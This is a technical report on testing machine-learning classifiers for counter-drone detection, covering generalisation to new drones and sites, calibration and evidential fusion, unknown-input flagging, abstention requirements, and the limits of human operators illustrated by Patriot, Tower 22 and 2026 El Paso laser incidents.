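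Reuter and colleagues also tested the Fraunhofer detector on five public collections recorded with other microphones at other sites. Most of the drones were different too, although some models may have appeared in the training data. A version trained from scratch detected 86.0% of drone segments in new recordings made with the familiar microphones and drones, and an average of 70.1% in the five public collections. A version first trained to recognise general sounds, then trained on artificially varied drone recordings, detected 92.1% and 82.5% respectively.

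Detection rates varied widely around the average. Both versions detected more than 98% of drone segments in two of the outside collections, better than on familiar equipment. In the hardest collection, the first version detected 16.6% and the second 66.2%. Some of that collection came from the web, where compression may have altered the sound. A lower score on new data can therefore reflect harder recordings as well as unfamiliar ones. The detector also scored lower, at 88.3%, in a separate recording campaign with the familiar microphones.

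| Experiment | What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, radio, two drone types | Whole recordings held out | Average F1 score | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Vilhurin and colleagues, Zvook's existing model | Season, location and type of site | Drone clips detected | 93.7% | 59.9% |
| Vilhurin and colleagues, best new model | Season, location and type of site | Drone clips detected | 97.0% | 73.9% |
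| Reuter and colleagues, trained from scratch | Microphones, sites and some drones | Drone segments detected | 86.0% | 70.1% |
| Reuter and colleagues, with general sounds and varied recordings | Microphones, sites and some drones | Drone segments detected | 92.1% | 82.5% |

These acoustic figures are for single clips or segments, and a system gets several chances to detect a drone. At 73.9% per clip, the chance of detecting a drone in at least one of two clips would be 93% if the misses were independent. Misses are rarely independent, because a drone too faint to detect in one clip is probably still faint nine seconds later. A buyer needs the results for each flight to know how serious the fall is.

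Rawat and colleagues report that a radio classifier's performance drops by more than 20% when it is trained on clean signals and used near active Wi-Fi, though they don't specify the measure. Tiras and Altinoluk (2025) found in *CrossRF* that radio fingerprinting, which identifies a transmitter from small peculiarities in its signal, gets significantly worse on a different frequency channel, even for identical drone models. They reduced the loss by training the network to ignore differences between channels.

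Newer data should make such tests easier. *A Multi-Scenario UAV RF Dataset with Real-World Acquisition and Signal Processing Benchmarking* (2026) covers 26 drones of eight models, recorded indoors and outdoors, on different days and with different receivers. An evaluator could use it to measure separately how a classifier performs on new drones of a model in its training data and on drones of a model absent from that data.

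Comparable experiments on radar are scarce. Wu and colleagues, for example, trained and tested their learned detector on samples from the same recordings. Ahmad and colleagues consider the shortage of representative labelled data the main obstacle to radar classifiers that generalise. Radar has different weaknesses from acoustic sensors, so the acoustic results don't show how much accuracy a radar classifier would lose in new conditions. A buyer therefore has to ask for a test of the radar itself.

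### How common such tests are

The review by Rawat and colleagues covers 184 studies, mostly published from 2019 to 2025, but doesn't report how many tested a classifier on drones or sites absent from its training data. Its summary tables list targets, data sources, methods and results but have no column for such tests, which suggests that reporting them isn't yet standard in the field.

The review contains indirect evidence that test conditions are often favourable. Five of the ten radar studies in its summary table used at least some simulated echoes. A sixth measured drones in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs stray reflections, and reported 99.88% accuracy. However, the ten studies are only a selection, and some concern missiles or airliners instead of small drones.

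Rawat and colleagues also note that most open datasets show drones in clear conditions with strong signals, and that there is a critical shortage of data from night flights, bad weather and electronic interference. They write that buyers currently rely on manufacturers' claims, which are often based on ideal laboratory conditions. This supports the case for common field trials, provided they include the conditions missing from the datasets.

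### Opponents who adapt

Unlike the weather, an opponent may study the system and look for conditions in which it fails. Published research shows that people can deliberately mislead learned signal classifiers. Rawat and colleagues cite work in which small changes to radar signals compromised a neural network's target recognition. They recommend that developers build in defences from the start, and note that datasets often leave out hostile action.

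Evaluators can test this digitally or physically. In a digital test, they alter stored recordings and run the classifier on them. They can easily repeat this thousands of times, but they may give themselves more control over the input than any opponent would have. In a physical test, a real sensor records real objects and signals, and its output passes through the detector and tracker before the classifier labels it. This is more realistic but covers far fewer cases. If the classifier fails a digital test, evaluators need to check for the same failure in a physical one. Passing a digital test shows nothing about changes they didn't try. The robustness proofs described earlier cover every change within a set limit, but an opponent can make changes outside it.

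A requirement that a system be "robust against deception" is testable only if it specifies what the testers know about the system, what they may change and by how much, how long they have, and which results count as failures. For example, a buyer might give testers the user manual but not the model, allow them ten days at a secure range, and require the system to detect at least 85% of drones under every approach they devise. Testers would need 19 independent flights without a miss to show that detection rate for one approach with 95% confidence. They should also count false alarms, since an opponent may benefit from exhausting the operators.

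The average result can be misleading. Suppose the testers try ten approaches, and detection stays at 95% for nine but falls to 40% for the tenth. The average is 89.5%, which seems acceptable, but an opponent who discovered the tenth approach would use it every time. Evaluators should report the lowest result and repeat that test with new flights, because the lowest of ten results is partly due to bad luck. They should also report how much effort the testers put in, because a system that withstood ten days of testing might not withstand a year of attempts by a well-equipped military.

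If the results are secret, a buyer can still tell an allied force or a legal reviewer which version the testers examined, under what rules, and whether it passed.

### Comparing the remedies

Developers can estimate performance on new drones by leaving one type out of training, testing the model on that type, and repeating this for every type. Here too, the buyer should ask for the lowest score as well as the average. The type left out also has to differ enough from those used in training. Rawat and colleagues point out that different drones from one manufacturer can have similar radio signals, so the test is easy if the training data includes a similar drone from the same manufacturer. Leaving out all the drones from that manufacturer would be safer.

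This method fits well into process assurance because it needs only existing recordings with accurate labels. It is not always possible, however. The Ukrainian dataset puts all small drones in one class because people often can't distinguish the types by ear, so nobody can calculate a score for each type. The number of types tested also limits what the test can prove. If a classifier passed on eight types chosen at random from those in use, it could still fail on up to 31% of types, at 95% confidence. Thousands of extra flights with the same eight types would not change that figure.

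A site acceptance test, in which testers try the system where it will be used before the buyer accepts it, is better at finding problems with the background, such as a roof fan or washing machine that was missing from the training data. The Ukrainian results strongly support local trials of this kind and weaken the case for relying on another agency's trial. Even a local trial in winter may predict spring performance poorly. A buyer could spread the test over several seasons, or accept the system provisionally and record the background again when the season changes. Testers can fly only the drones they have, so a site test provides little evidence about future types.

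An independent red team, a group that plays the opponent, can find weaknesses that neither method would reveal, because its members adjust the test conditions as they learn. The team should not report to the supplier or to the people responsible for the purchase. Red-team tests are a kind of field trial, but they also depend on disclosure, because a team without access to the development records may spend most of its time rediscovering gaps the supplier already knows about.

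Using several kinds of sensor reduces the effect of any one sensor failing. In one experiment that Rawat and colleagues review, accuracy rose from 67% with an ordinary camera to 78% when the system also used a thermal camera and a microphone. The experiment did not test whether the gain holds for new drones or sites.

A new type of drone can be harder for several sensors to detect at once. Suppose a radar and a microphone each miss 10% of familiar drones, and a detection by either raises an alarm. If their misses are independent, the system misses 1%. If each sensor misses 40% of an unfamiliar type, the system misses 16%, even if the misses are still independent. A buyer who multiplied the error rates from tests on familiar drones would expect 1%. The combined system therefore needs its own tests with unfamiliar drones, including some with one sensor switched off to measure how well the remaining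 sensors detect them.

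## Whether a model can signal its own unreliability

No test programme can include every drone that an opponent may fly next year. These gaps would matter less if a classifier reliably flagged inputs it couldn't handle, because a new drone would then reach the operator as "unknown" instead of being dismissed as a bird. Kshirsagar argues in *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems* that a confidently wrong output is more dangerous than no output.

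Developers can provide such a warning through unfamiliar-input detection or abstention. Unfamiliar-input detection, also called out-of-distribution detection or open-set recognition, flags a signal that differs too much from the training data. With abstention, the component withholds its label when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A faint echo could justify abstention even if it comes from a familiar quadcopter. A conformal set that contains both "drone" and "bird" also works as an abstention. All of these methods depend on the quality of the model's confidence scores.

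### What calibration error measures

To calculate the expected calibration error, testers sort the outputs into bands by confidence. In each band they compare the average confidence with the share of outputs that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in band b and N is the total. Suppose 600 of 1,000 outputs have an average confidence of 0.95 and 90% of them are right, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 66% of them are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.046.

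Bands with more tracks count for more, so where drones are rare the figure can be low even when most alarms are false. Suppose that of 10,000 tracks, 9,990 have a drone score near 0 and none of these is a drone. The other ten score 0.9, but only one is a drone. Those ten add only 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008 to the error, although nine of the ten alarms are false. The airbase requirement avoids this by limiting the gap in every band.

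A calibrated score can also be useless for finding mistakes. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and gives every label a confidence of 0.9, its calibration error is zero, but nobody can use the scores to tell which labels are wrong. Researchers therefore also measure the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.5.

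### A score of 0.9 where one track in 1,000 is a drone

A score calibrated where half the tracks are drones is far too high where drones are rare. A score of 0.9 means that the signal has raised the odds that a track is a drone from 1:1 to 9:1. Where one track in 1,000 is a drone, the same signal raises the odds from 1:999 to 9:999, a probability of about 0.9%.

The signal would have to multiply the odds by 9 × 999 = 8,991 to give a 90% chance at this site. That corresponds to a score of 0.9999 on the original scale, and few test sets are large enough to check calibration at that level.

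The problem can arise even if the training recordings contain few drones. In the acoustic system EchoHawk, Shulman weights training errors in inverse proportion to the size of each class, so the few drone recordings count as much as all the others together. This stops the network from ignoring drones, but it pushes the scores towards what they would be at a site where half the sounds are drones. Developers then have to convert the scores before anyone sees them. The conversion assumes that only the proportion of drones has changed, so it would still give wrong results near a roof fan whose sound was missing from the calibration data.

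### Temperature scaling, ensembles and evidential outputs

A neural network usually computes a raw score z for each label and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Temperature scaling divides a trained network's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. T is normally 1. Developers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit labelled examples kept out of training. With raw scores of 4 for "drone" and 1 for "bird", the probability of a drone is 95% at T = 1 and 82% at T = 2.

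Temperature scaling takes little compute and often corrects overconfidence. But with two labels, it never changes how outputs rank by confidence, so it doesn't help identify which ones are wrong. It also can't correct for drones being rare. A probability of 50% stays at 50% at any temperature, but the correct probability at the site above would be 0.1%.

An ensemble is a group of networks, say five, that developers train on the same task from different random starting points. The system runs all five and averages their probabilities. If they give 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.25 for "drone", the average is 0.6, and the wide spread suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer. If all five give 0.6, the signal itself is probably ambiguous. Running five networks takes five times the computing of running one. All five may also give the same wrong answer for a new drone, because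 they learned from the same recordings.

Evidential learning aims to get similar information from one network in four steps:

1. For each of K labels, the network produces an amount of evidence e_k, which is zero or more.
2. The software adds 1 to each amount, so α_k = e_k + 1, and calculates the sum S = Σ α_k.
3. The probability of a label is α_k / S.
4. The uncertainty, called vacuity, is u = K / S. It is 1 when there is no evidence and falls as evidence accumulates.

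| Evidence for "drone" | Evidence for "bird" | Probability of a drone | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

An ordinary network would give 0.50 in both of the last two cases, although the signal resembles both objects in one and neither in the other. A network that outputs evidence for each label is trained with a penalty on evidence for wrong labels. But it learns from familiar examples how much evidence to output, so it isn't guaranteed to output little for an unknown drone.

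Confident failures also occur when drones plan their own paths. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) found that 11% to 36% of unsafe states occurred in flights with no significant uncertainty.

### Combining evidence from two sensors

Evidential outputs should make it easier to combine sensors, because a sensor with little evidence can count for less. The usual method is the Dempster–Shafer rule. It converts each sensor's evidence into beliefs, b_k = e_k / S, which add up to 1 together with the uncertainty u. For two sensors, the combined values are:

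- b_k = (b¹_k · b²_k + b¹_k · u² + b²_k · u¹) / (1 − C)
- u = u¹ · u² / (1 − C)

The superscripts identify the sensors. C measures the conflict between the sensors by summing the products of their beliefs in different labels.

Suppose the outputs of a camera and a microphone each assign a belief of 0.6 to "drone" and leave an uncertainty of 0.4. There is no conflict, so the combined belief is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84. The rule treats agreement as independent confirmation, which is reasonable for a camera and a microphone but doubtful for two cameras that may both mistake the same bird for a drone.

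Now suppose the camera has a belief of 0.9 in "drone" and the microphone has a belief of 0.9 in "bird", each with an uncertainty of 0.1. The conflict is 0.81, and the combined belief is 0.47 for each label. The combined uncertainty is 0.01 / 0.19, or about 0.05, which is about half of each sensor's original uncertainty even though the two sensors contradict each other.

### Three anti-drone benchmarks

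*Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*, a September 2026 preprint by Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag of the University of Amsterdam, tests these ideas on three public datasets. The team retrained existing systems, then replaced one part at a time.

| Dataset and task | Measure | Ordinary outputs | Evidential outputs, averaged | Evidential outputs, Dempster–Shafer |
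|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiUAV600: follow one drone in thermal video | Tracking accuracy | 0.572 | 0.562 (one sensor, no fusion) | Not applicable |
| TRIDENT: drone or no drone, from video, sound and radio | Correct labels | 92.4% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| MM-UAV: follow drones in colour and thermal video | Tracking score on colour images | 64.3 | 55.9 | 56.6 |

The gain of 4.8 percentage points on TRIDENT is the best result for evidential outputs. The 1,320 test segments came from only 33 independent clips, so the team resampled whole clips to estimate the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.6 to 11.1 points, so there is probably a gain, but its size is very uncertain.

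When the team added noise to the video and sound but left the radio signal clean, Dempster–Shafer fusion scored 0.3 points higher than plain averaging, a difference well within the range of chance. When they degraded all three, averaging scored 65.7% and Dempster–Shafer 63.9%, barely above the 63.6% from always answering "drone". Dempster–Shafer's calibration error also rose from 0.091 to 0.328, so its confidence became less reliable in the conditions where a warning would have been most useful.

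On the thermal videos, evidential outputs raised the number of empty frames in which the system drew a box from 80 to 290. A limit on uncertainty cut this to 117, but it removed 17 of the detector's correct detections and only one of its false ones. This dataset also shows that calibration error can be misleading. Temperature scaling lowered it from 0.866 to 0.394 by pushing every confidence to about 0.5, without changing any decisions.

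Golovchits and colleagues also used uncertainty to switch off unreliable sensors. On TRIDENT, this lowered accuracy by about 5.7 points and saved no time, because the software still processed every signal before selecting which to ignore.

On MM-UAV, uncertainty ranked errors at about 0.96 over all detections. This result is less impressive than it looks because the analysis included every candidate detection with a score above 0.001, and 85% of them were errors. Most of these errors scored below the tracker's minimum of 0.3, so the tracker would have discarded them anyway.

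An example shows how little the 0.96 proves. Take 1,000 detections, of which 150 are correct, 800 are obvious errors with scores near zero, and 50 are confident errors. Suppose the uncertainty is higher for every obvious error than for any correct detection, but no better than a coin toss on the confident errors. The overall figure is still

(800 × 1 + 50 × 0.5) / 850 ≈ 0.97.

An operator would see only the confident detections. Among those in the real data, the evidential uncertainty score had some value, but it scored 0.82, against 0.87 for the ordinary detection score. The intervals overlap, so the evidential score may not be worse, but there is no sign that it is better.

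The definitions help explain this. On MM-UAV, the team fixed the evidence for "background", so each camera's uncertainty equals 2(1 − p), where p is its probability of a drone, and adds no information to p. The ordinary detection score contains more information because it multiplies p by a separate estimate of whether any object is present.

The study is a preprint that uses public data with artificial noise, and the team trained each tracking version only once. It wasn't designed to test unfamiliar types of drone, and it includes no radar data. Its negative results are still useful to a buyer because they show that a supplier who advertises evidential outputs or Dempster–Shafer fusion needs to compare them with the ordinary score and plain averaging.

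*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tests a rule that reduces both sensors' beliefs when they conflict. In the example where the camera and microphone contradict each other, the rule would raise the combined uncertainty to 0.83. On paired colour and thermal video, it performed exactly like averaging, because a drone was in view in 94% to 99% of frames and the cameras almost never contradicted each other. The calibration error was fairly low, at 0.057, but the uncertainty of outputs that favoured "drone" never reached even the lowest warning threshold.

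Fusion also produced more false alarms, which the headline accuracy doesn't show. On test frames without a drone, the fused system was right 69% of the time, compared with 89% for the thermal camera alone and 94% for the colour camera alone. The fusion rule treats a camera that detects nothing as providing no information, rather than as evidence that there is no drone, so that camera can't counter a false detection by the other. Two of the three authors also worked on the Golovchits study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

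### Recognising unknown drones

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested unfamiliar-input detection more directly, on radio signals, in *Cognitive Fusion of ZC Sequences and Time-Frequency Images for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They kept a hand-built drone with DJI radio modules out of training. Their best network identified 96.2% of signals correctly but recognised the unseen drone as unknown in only 78.8% of cases. Three simpler networks, which used one type of input and ordinary softmax confidence, did so in 13.6% to 42.9% of cases. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that a new drone will produce low softmax confidence.

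Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, trained a network on 20 known classes and tested it with five unknown ones. It recognised 96.1% of the unknown signals with noise removal and 65.0% without it. The test was fairly easy because the team left out the weak recordings from medium and long range, and many of the remaining signals came from drones hovering indoors 5 metres from the receiver. A new drone at the edge of a base's coverage would produce the kind of weak signal the test excluded.

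Accuracy on known classes fell from 99.4% to 95.1% once the network could answer "unknown", and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged nearly 5% of known signals as unknown. About a fifth of the test signals were unknown, so five in six flags were correct. If only one signal in 100 were unknown, about one flag in six would be correct.

Another method measures how far a signal lies from the known types. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (Liu, Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to turn each signal into a list of features, then calculates the distance from those features to the centre of each known type, allowing for how widely that type normally varies. If the distance to the nearest type is more than three standard deviations above the average for that type, the software flags the signal as unknown. The paper reports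 that the method successfully rejected unknown types in a test with 18 known and six unknown types.

Liu and colleagues treat the limit as a 99.7% boundary, which assumes that the distances follow a normal distribution. Even if they do, a site with 10,000 familiar tracks a day would get 30 false flags a day, a rate of 0.3%. The software then groups the flagged signals into possible new types and learns them. It split one unknown drone into two groups, apparently because its signals differed between hovering, recording and navigating.

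DroneShield, the maker of RfAI-3, claims that its software can also reuse the signature of an unfamiliar signal as a reference when similar activity appears later. Military and Aerospace Electronics points out that such a signal may come from equipment unrelated to drones. Without published error rates, a buyer should test the claim.

For radar, the closest evidence concerns pulses that other radars transmit, not echoes from drones. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, used simulated pulses to test abstention, where a model can decline to label an input. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the work. On one dataset, 86.4% of labels were right when the model labelled every input, and 95.0% were right when it labelled 80% of them (80% coverage).

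For 1,000 pulses, these figures mean that withholding 200 labels cut the errors from 136 to 40. Of the withheld labels, 96 would have been wrong and 104 right. This is a real improvement, but withholding so many labels is a serious drawback if each unlabeled pulse could come from a drone. Rabie and colleagues also applied the same threshold to all signal strengths, so the model could withhold far more than 20% of labels on weak signals.

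These results justify including a flag for unfamiliar inputs, but not relying on it in place of tests with new drones. The flag is a learned function or a threshold that developers set on known data, so it has the same weakness as the classifier. The evidence for it covers only the few types that researchers held back.

### How to write and test an abstention requirement

A requirement for high accuracy on the tracks that a component labels is easy to satisfy by abstaining. If a classifier labels 60 of 100 drones correctly and declines the other 40, its accuracy is 100% and its detection rate is 60%. The requirement therefore has to limit how many drones the component may decline. For the airbase, with illustrative thresholds, it could read as follows:

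- Under the operating conditions, the component shall label each track "drone", "not a drone" or "unknown" within 20 seconds of its start.
- It shall label no more than 3% of drones of familiar types "unknown", and no more than 5% in any band of signal-to-noise ratio.
- It shall label no more than five other familiar tracks a day "unknown".
- For each drone type that the buyer has kept out of training, it shall label at least 80% of tracks "drone" or "unknown".
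- Testers shall show every limit with 95% confidence, using the same version and thresholds as for all the other requirements.

With two drones a day, a limit of 3% allows one declined drone about every 17 days. Declined drones still count as misses under the earlier requirement that the component label 95% of drones as drones, so a supplier can't improve the detection rate by having the component abstain. The limit for each band of signal strength prevents the component from declining nearly all distant drones while labeling the easy ones.

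The rule for new drone types accepts either "drone" or "unknown" because both labels bring the track to someone's attention. The earlier requirement on unfamiliar inputs gives credit only for flagging an input as unknown, so it would penalise a classifier that correctly recognised a new quadcopter as a drone. The buyer should apply the rule for new types to drones and keep the earlier requirement for other unfamiliar objects.

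Five false flags a day among 10,000 tracks is a rate of 0.05%. The network that Gao and colleagues tested would produce nearly 500 a day if its rate on radio signals carried over to these tracks. A supplier may therefore have to show a large improvement on published results. Otherwise, the buyer may have to accept more false flags or fewer recognised drones.

Testers can check the requirement in four steps:

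1. They fly familiar drones across all bands of signal strength and record whether each ends up as "drone", "not a drone" or "unknown". To show the 3% limit, they need 99 independent flights without a declined drone, or 157 with one.
2. They fly the types that the buyer kept from the supplier, at long range as well as short. For each type, 14 independent flights in which the component never answers "not a drone" are enough to show the 80% limit.
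3. They record ordinary traffic over many days and count the tracks labelled "unknown" on each day.
4. They list every wrong label that came with high confidence. If they also report how well uncertainty ranks errors, they calculate it only for tracks that would reach an operator.

The buyer also has to decide what happens to a track labelled "unknown". Suppose a drone starts 3,000 metres away and flies at 15 metres per second. The component takes the full 20 seconds to label it "unknown", and a camera then needs 30 seconds to check it. The drone is now 2,250 metres away and will arrive in two and a half minutes, but the unit needs three minutes to respond. At this base, "unknown" therefore has to start the response just as "drone" does, and the five false flags a day add to the two false alarms the specification already allows.

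## Whether human operators can catch the errors

At the airbase, a track labelled "drone" or "unknown" goes to an operator, and many policies on military AI rely on the operator to catch the machine's mistakes. Janssens and Middeldorp doubt that this can work. They consider it "cognitively impossible" for a commander to review a model's outputs in real time, partly because the model analyses more data than a person can take in. They also point out that if a commander could do the same analysis, the unit would have little reason to use machine learning.

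They give no experimental evidence, but simple arithmetic supports their claim for the full stream of tracks. An operator who spent ten seconds on each of the quiet site's 10,000 daily tracks would need almost 28 hours a day. Checking a single alarm is much easier, because the operator can look at the object through a camera instead of repeating the model's analysis. However, an operator who checks only alarms can reject a bird that the classifier labelled "drone" but never sees a drone that it labelled "bird".

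### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented cases of human operators failing to catch a system's errors involve Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system identified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

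The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado's loss, summarized publicly in 2004, found that the criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile were too broad and that the Tornado's flight path met them. The battery's crew made an independent check by sending an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer by transponder. They got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The battery also lacked one set of codes, and the crew had poor contact with their headquarters because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

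The crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little training in recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, reported that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in the 30 days the board examined, Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. The board recommended involving operators more and supporting them with new software, displays and training.

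No learned model is known to have been involved. The inquiry describes fixed criteria that engineers had written, so the same problem can arise with any automatic classifier.

### Tower 22, 2024

On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit living quarters at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 40 people. US officials first suggested that the defenders might have confused it with a US drone returning at about the same time. In other early accounts, officials said it had probably flown too low for the outpost to detect.

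These accounts were preliminary, and they point to different remedies. If the defenders confused the two drones, they needed a better way to tell which one was theirs, such as a live record of friendly flights. If they never detected the attacker, no operator had a track to check, and only better sensors could have helped. Machine learning is not known to have contributed to the failure in either account.

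### Two laser incidents in Texas, 2026

In February 2026, US forces and border officers near El Paso twice fired a counter-drone laser in error. In the first incident, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) staff used a laser on loan from the Pentagon to fire at what they took for a drug cartel's drone. The military had trained the staff, according to CBS News' *Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers*. A US official later told NPR that the target appeared to have been a party balloon (Michigan Public, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) also identifies the target as Mylar balloons, but Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the laser hit nothing.

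The FAA had not finished reviewing the laser's risks to aircraft when it closed the airspace over El Paso up to 18,000 feet. It planned a ten-day closure but reopened the airspace after about eight hours (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026, *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system*).

About two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock shot down a small CBP drone, which the agency had launched without telling the military task force at the border. In a joint statement, the agencies called the drone "seemingly threatening". The FAA expanded flight restrictions in the area until 24 June (Altman and Newdick, 2026, *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*).

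The weapon was a LOCUST laser. Its manufacturer, AeroVironment, says in the data sheet *LOCUST Directed Energy Counter-UAS System* (2026) that "advanced AI" supports tracking, identification and engagement. It isn't publicly known whether a learned model labelled either target or whether the crews relied on such a label. The data sheet also advertises a telescope and high-definition video for evaluating threats. If these worked as advertised at El Paso, the crew had images of the balloon and still fired, so providing a camera is not enough to show that operators can identify what they see.

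The target at Fort Hancock was a drone, so a perfect "drone or not" classifier would have labeled it correctly. A camera image might not have shown who owned it. The soldiers needed to know that CBP was flying there, and CBP could have told them, so no sensor had to detect it.

The Pentagon and the FAA later tested the safety controls on the Army's laser. The laser does not fire when it detects signals from aircraft, and during the test it shut down because of an airliner approaching Albuquerque, miles from the range, DefenseScoop reports. This shut-off is a useful check on the operator because it relies on separate evidence. But the resulting safety assessment concerns risks to passenger aircraft (FAA, 2026). A party balloon sends no signal and small drones often carry no transponder, so the shut-off would probably not have prevented the first error and might not have prevented the second.

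By September, the military had shot down 11 drones with a laser in less than two weeks and was coordinating regularly with the FAA, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. To measure how reliable identification has become, the military would also have to count the friendly drones and harmless objects that crews targeted or nearly targeted.

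### Automation bias and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Under-reliance is the opposite error, ignoring an output that is more reliable than one's own judgement. A human factors annex to the European Defence Agency's white paper describes the aim as calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy the system is.

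In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and all had instruments that were always right. When the aid failed to point out an event, participants with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, participants followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it. Students are a poor substitute for trained crews, but the experiment shows that people may not use independent evidence even when it is in front of them.

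Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a task closer to air defence. In a preregistered experiment, they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and descriptions of how well the adviser performed also affected how people used the advice.

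The participants came from the general public and faced no danger, so these effects may differ in size in a military unit. The study also measured general knowledge of AI, not training on a particular system. Still, the results give a buyer reason to doubt that a short introductory course will prevent automation bias, and reason to test operators at several levels of experience.

False alarms can make operators rely too little on the system. In an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), participants worked on another task while alarms sounded, and the share of true alarms varied between groups. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If operators did the same at a site where only 2% of alarms are real, they would ignore nearly all alarms, including nearly all the real ones. A 2% share is well outside the range the experiment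 covered, but the tendency to respond less when fewer alarms are true is still worrying.

Even careful operators can miss rare objects. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005), people searched simulated luggage images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. An operator who has looked at 50 birds in a row may similarly dismiss a real drone on the camera.

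Experiments with counter-drone operators are much harder to find. Researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy have drawn lessons from trials with several manufacturers' systems, but they don't report the number of operators or the size of any effect.

### Why a label alone gives the operator nothing to check

An operator who sees only the classifier's label and confidence score cannot tell a bird from a drone when both appear as "drone, 0.9". The operator may approve all such alarms or only half of them, but has no way to approve drones at a higher rate than birds.

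In terms of odds, the effect of the operator's approval is

odds after approval = odds before × P(approve | drone, output) / P(approve | bird, output).

An operator who has only the classifier's output to go on is as likely to approve a false alarm as a true one. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so approval doesn't change the odds that an alarm is real. At the quiet site described earlier, the classifier produces 1.9 true alarms and 100 false ones a day. If the operator approves 90% of them, about 1.7 true and 90 false alarms remain, and still only about 2% are real.

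A camera can help the operator catch errors if the image shows more than the radar classifier could measure. If the operator confirms 98% of real drones and 5% of false alarms, about 1.9 true and 5 false alarms remain, so 27% of the confirmed alarms are real. Knowledge of friendly flights can also count as independent evidence. The model's confidence scores and explanations of its own output are not independent, because they come from the same model as the label.

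Buyers have to measure the operator's error rate on cases the classifier got wrong, because multiplying the two separate error rates can understate how often both fail. Suppose the classifier labels 1% of birds as drones, and operators wrongly confirm 5% of ordinary birds as drones in a camera test. Multiplying the two gives a joint error rate of 0.05%. But the classifier's mistakes are more likely to involve distant birds gliding steadily, which also look like drones on camera. If operators confirm 30% of the birds the classifier mislabels, the joint rate is 0.3%, six times as high.

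### How operators verify fused tracks and handle alerts

A modern display fuses the sensors' reports into tracks, each of which may include radar positions, a radio detection and a camera image. According to *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026), the operator has to decide whether a track is a bird or a drone, follow it from one sensor to another, and alert the right authority. In many dangerous situations, there are only "a few tens of seconds" to detect, classify, escalate and respond.

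The Royal Military Academy team recommends the following sequence for a high-priority alert:

1. The operator selects the track, and this single action also points the camera at it and opens a small sensor panel.
2. A compact bundle of evidence appears beside the track, with the latest camera image, a short track history and any radio identification.
3. The display shows how old the data are, how uncertain the position is and how much each sensor contributed to the assessment.
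4. If the track disappeared for a moment, the operator can replay the last 15 to 30 seconds.
5. The operator confirms, dismisses or escalates the alert with one key, and the system records the reason for any dismissal.

Operators should see each sensor's contribution because a fused track can look better supported than it is. If the radar has cued the camera but the camera hasn't found anything, the track still rests on the radar alone. The display should therefore distinguish a camera that has detected a drone from one that is only pointed where the radar cued it.

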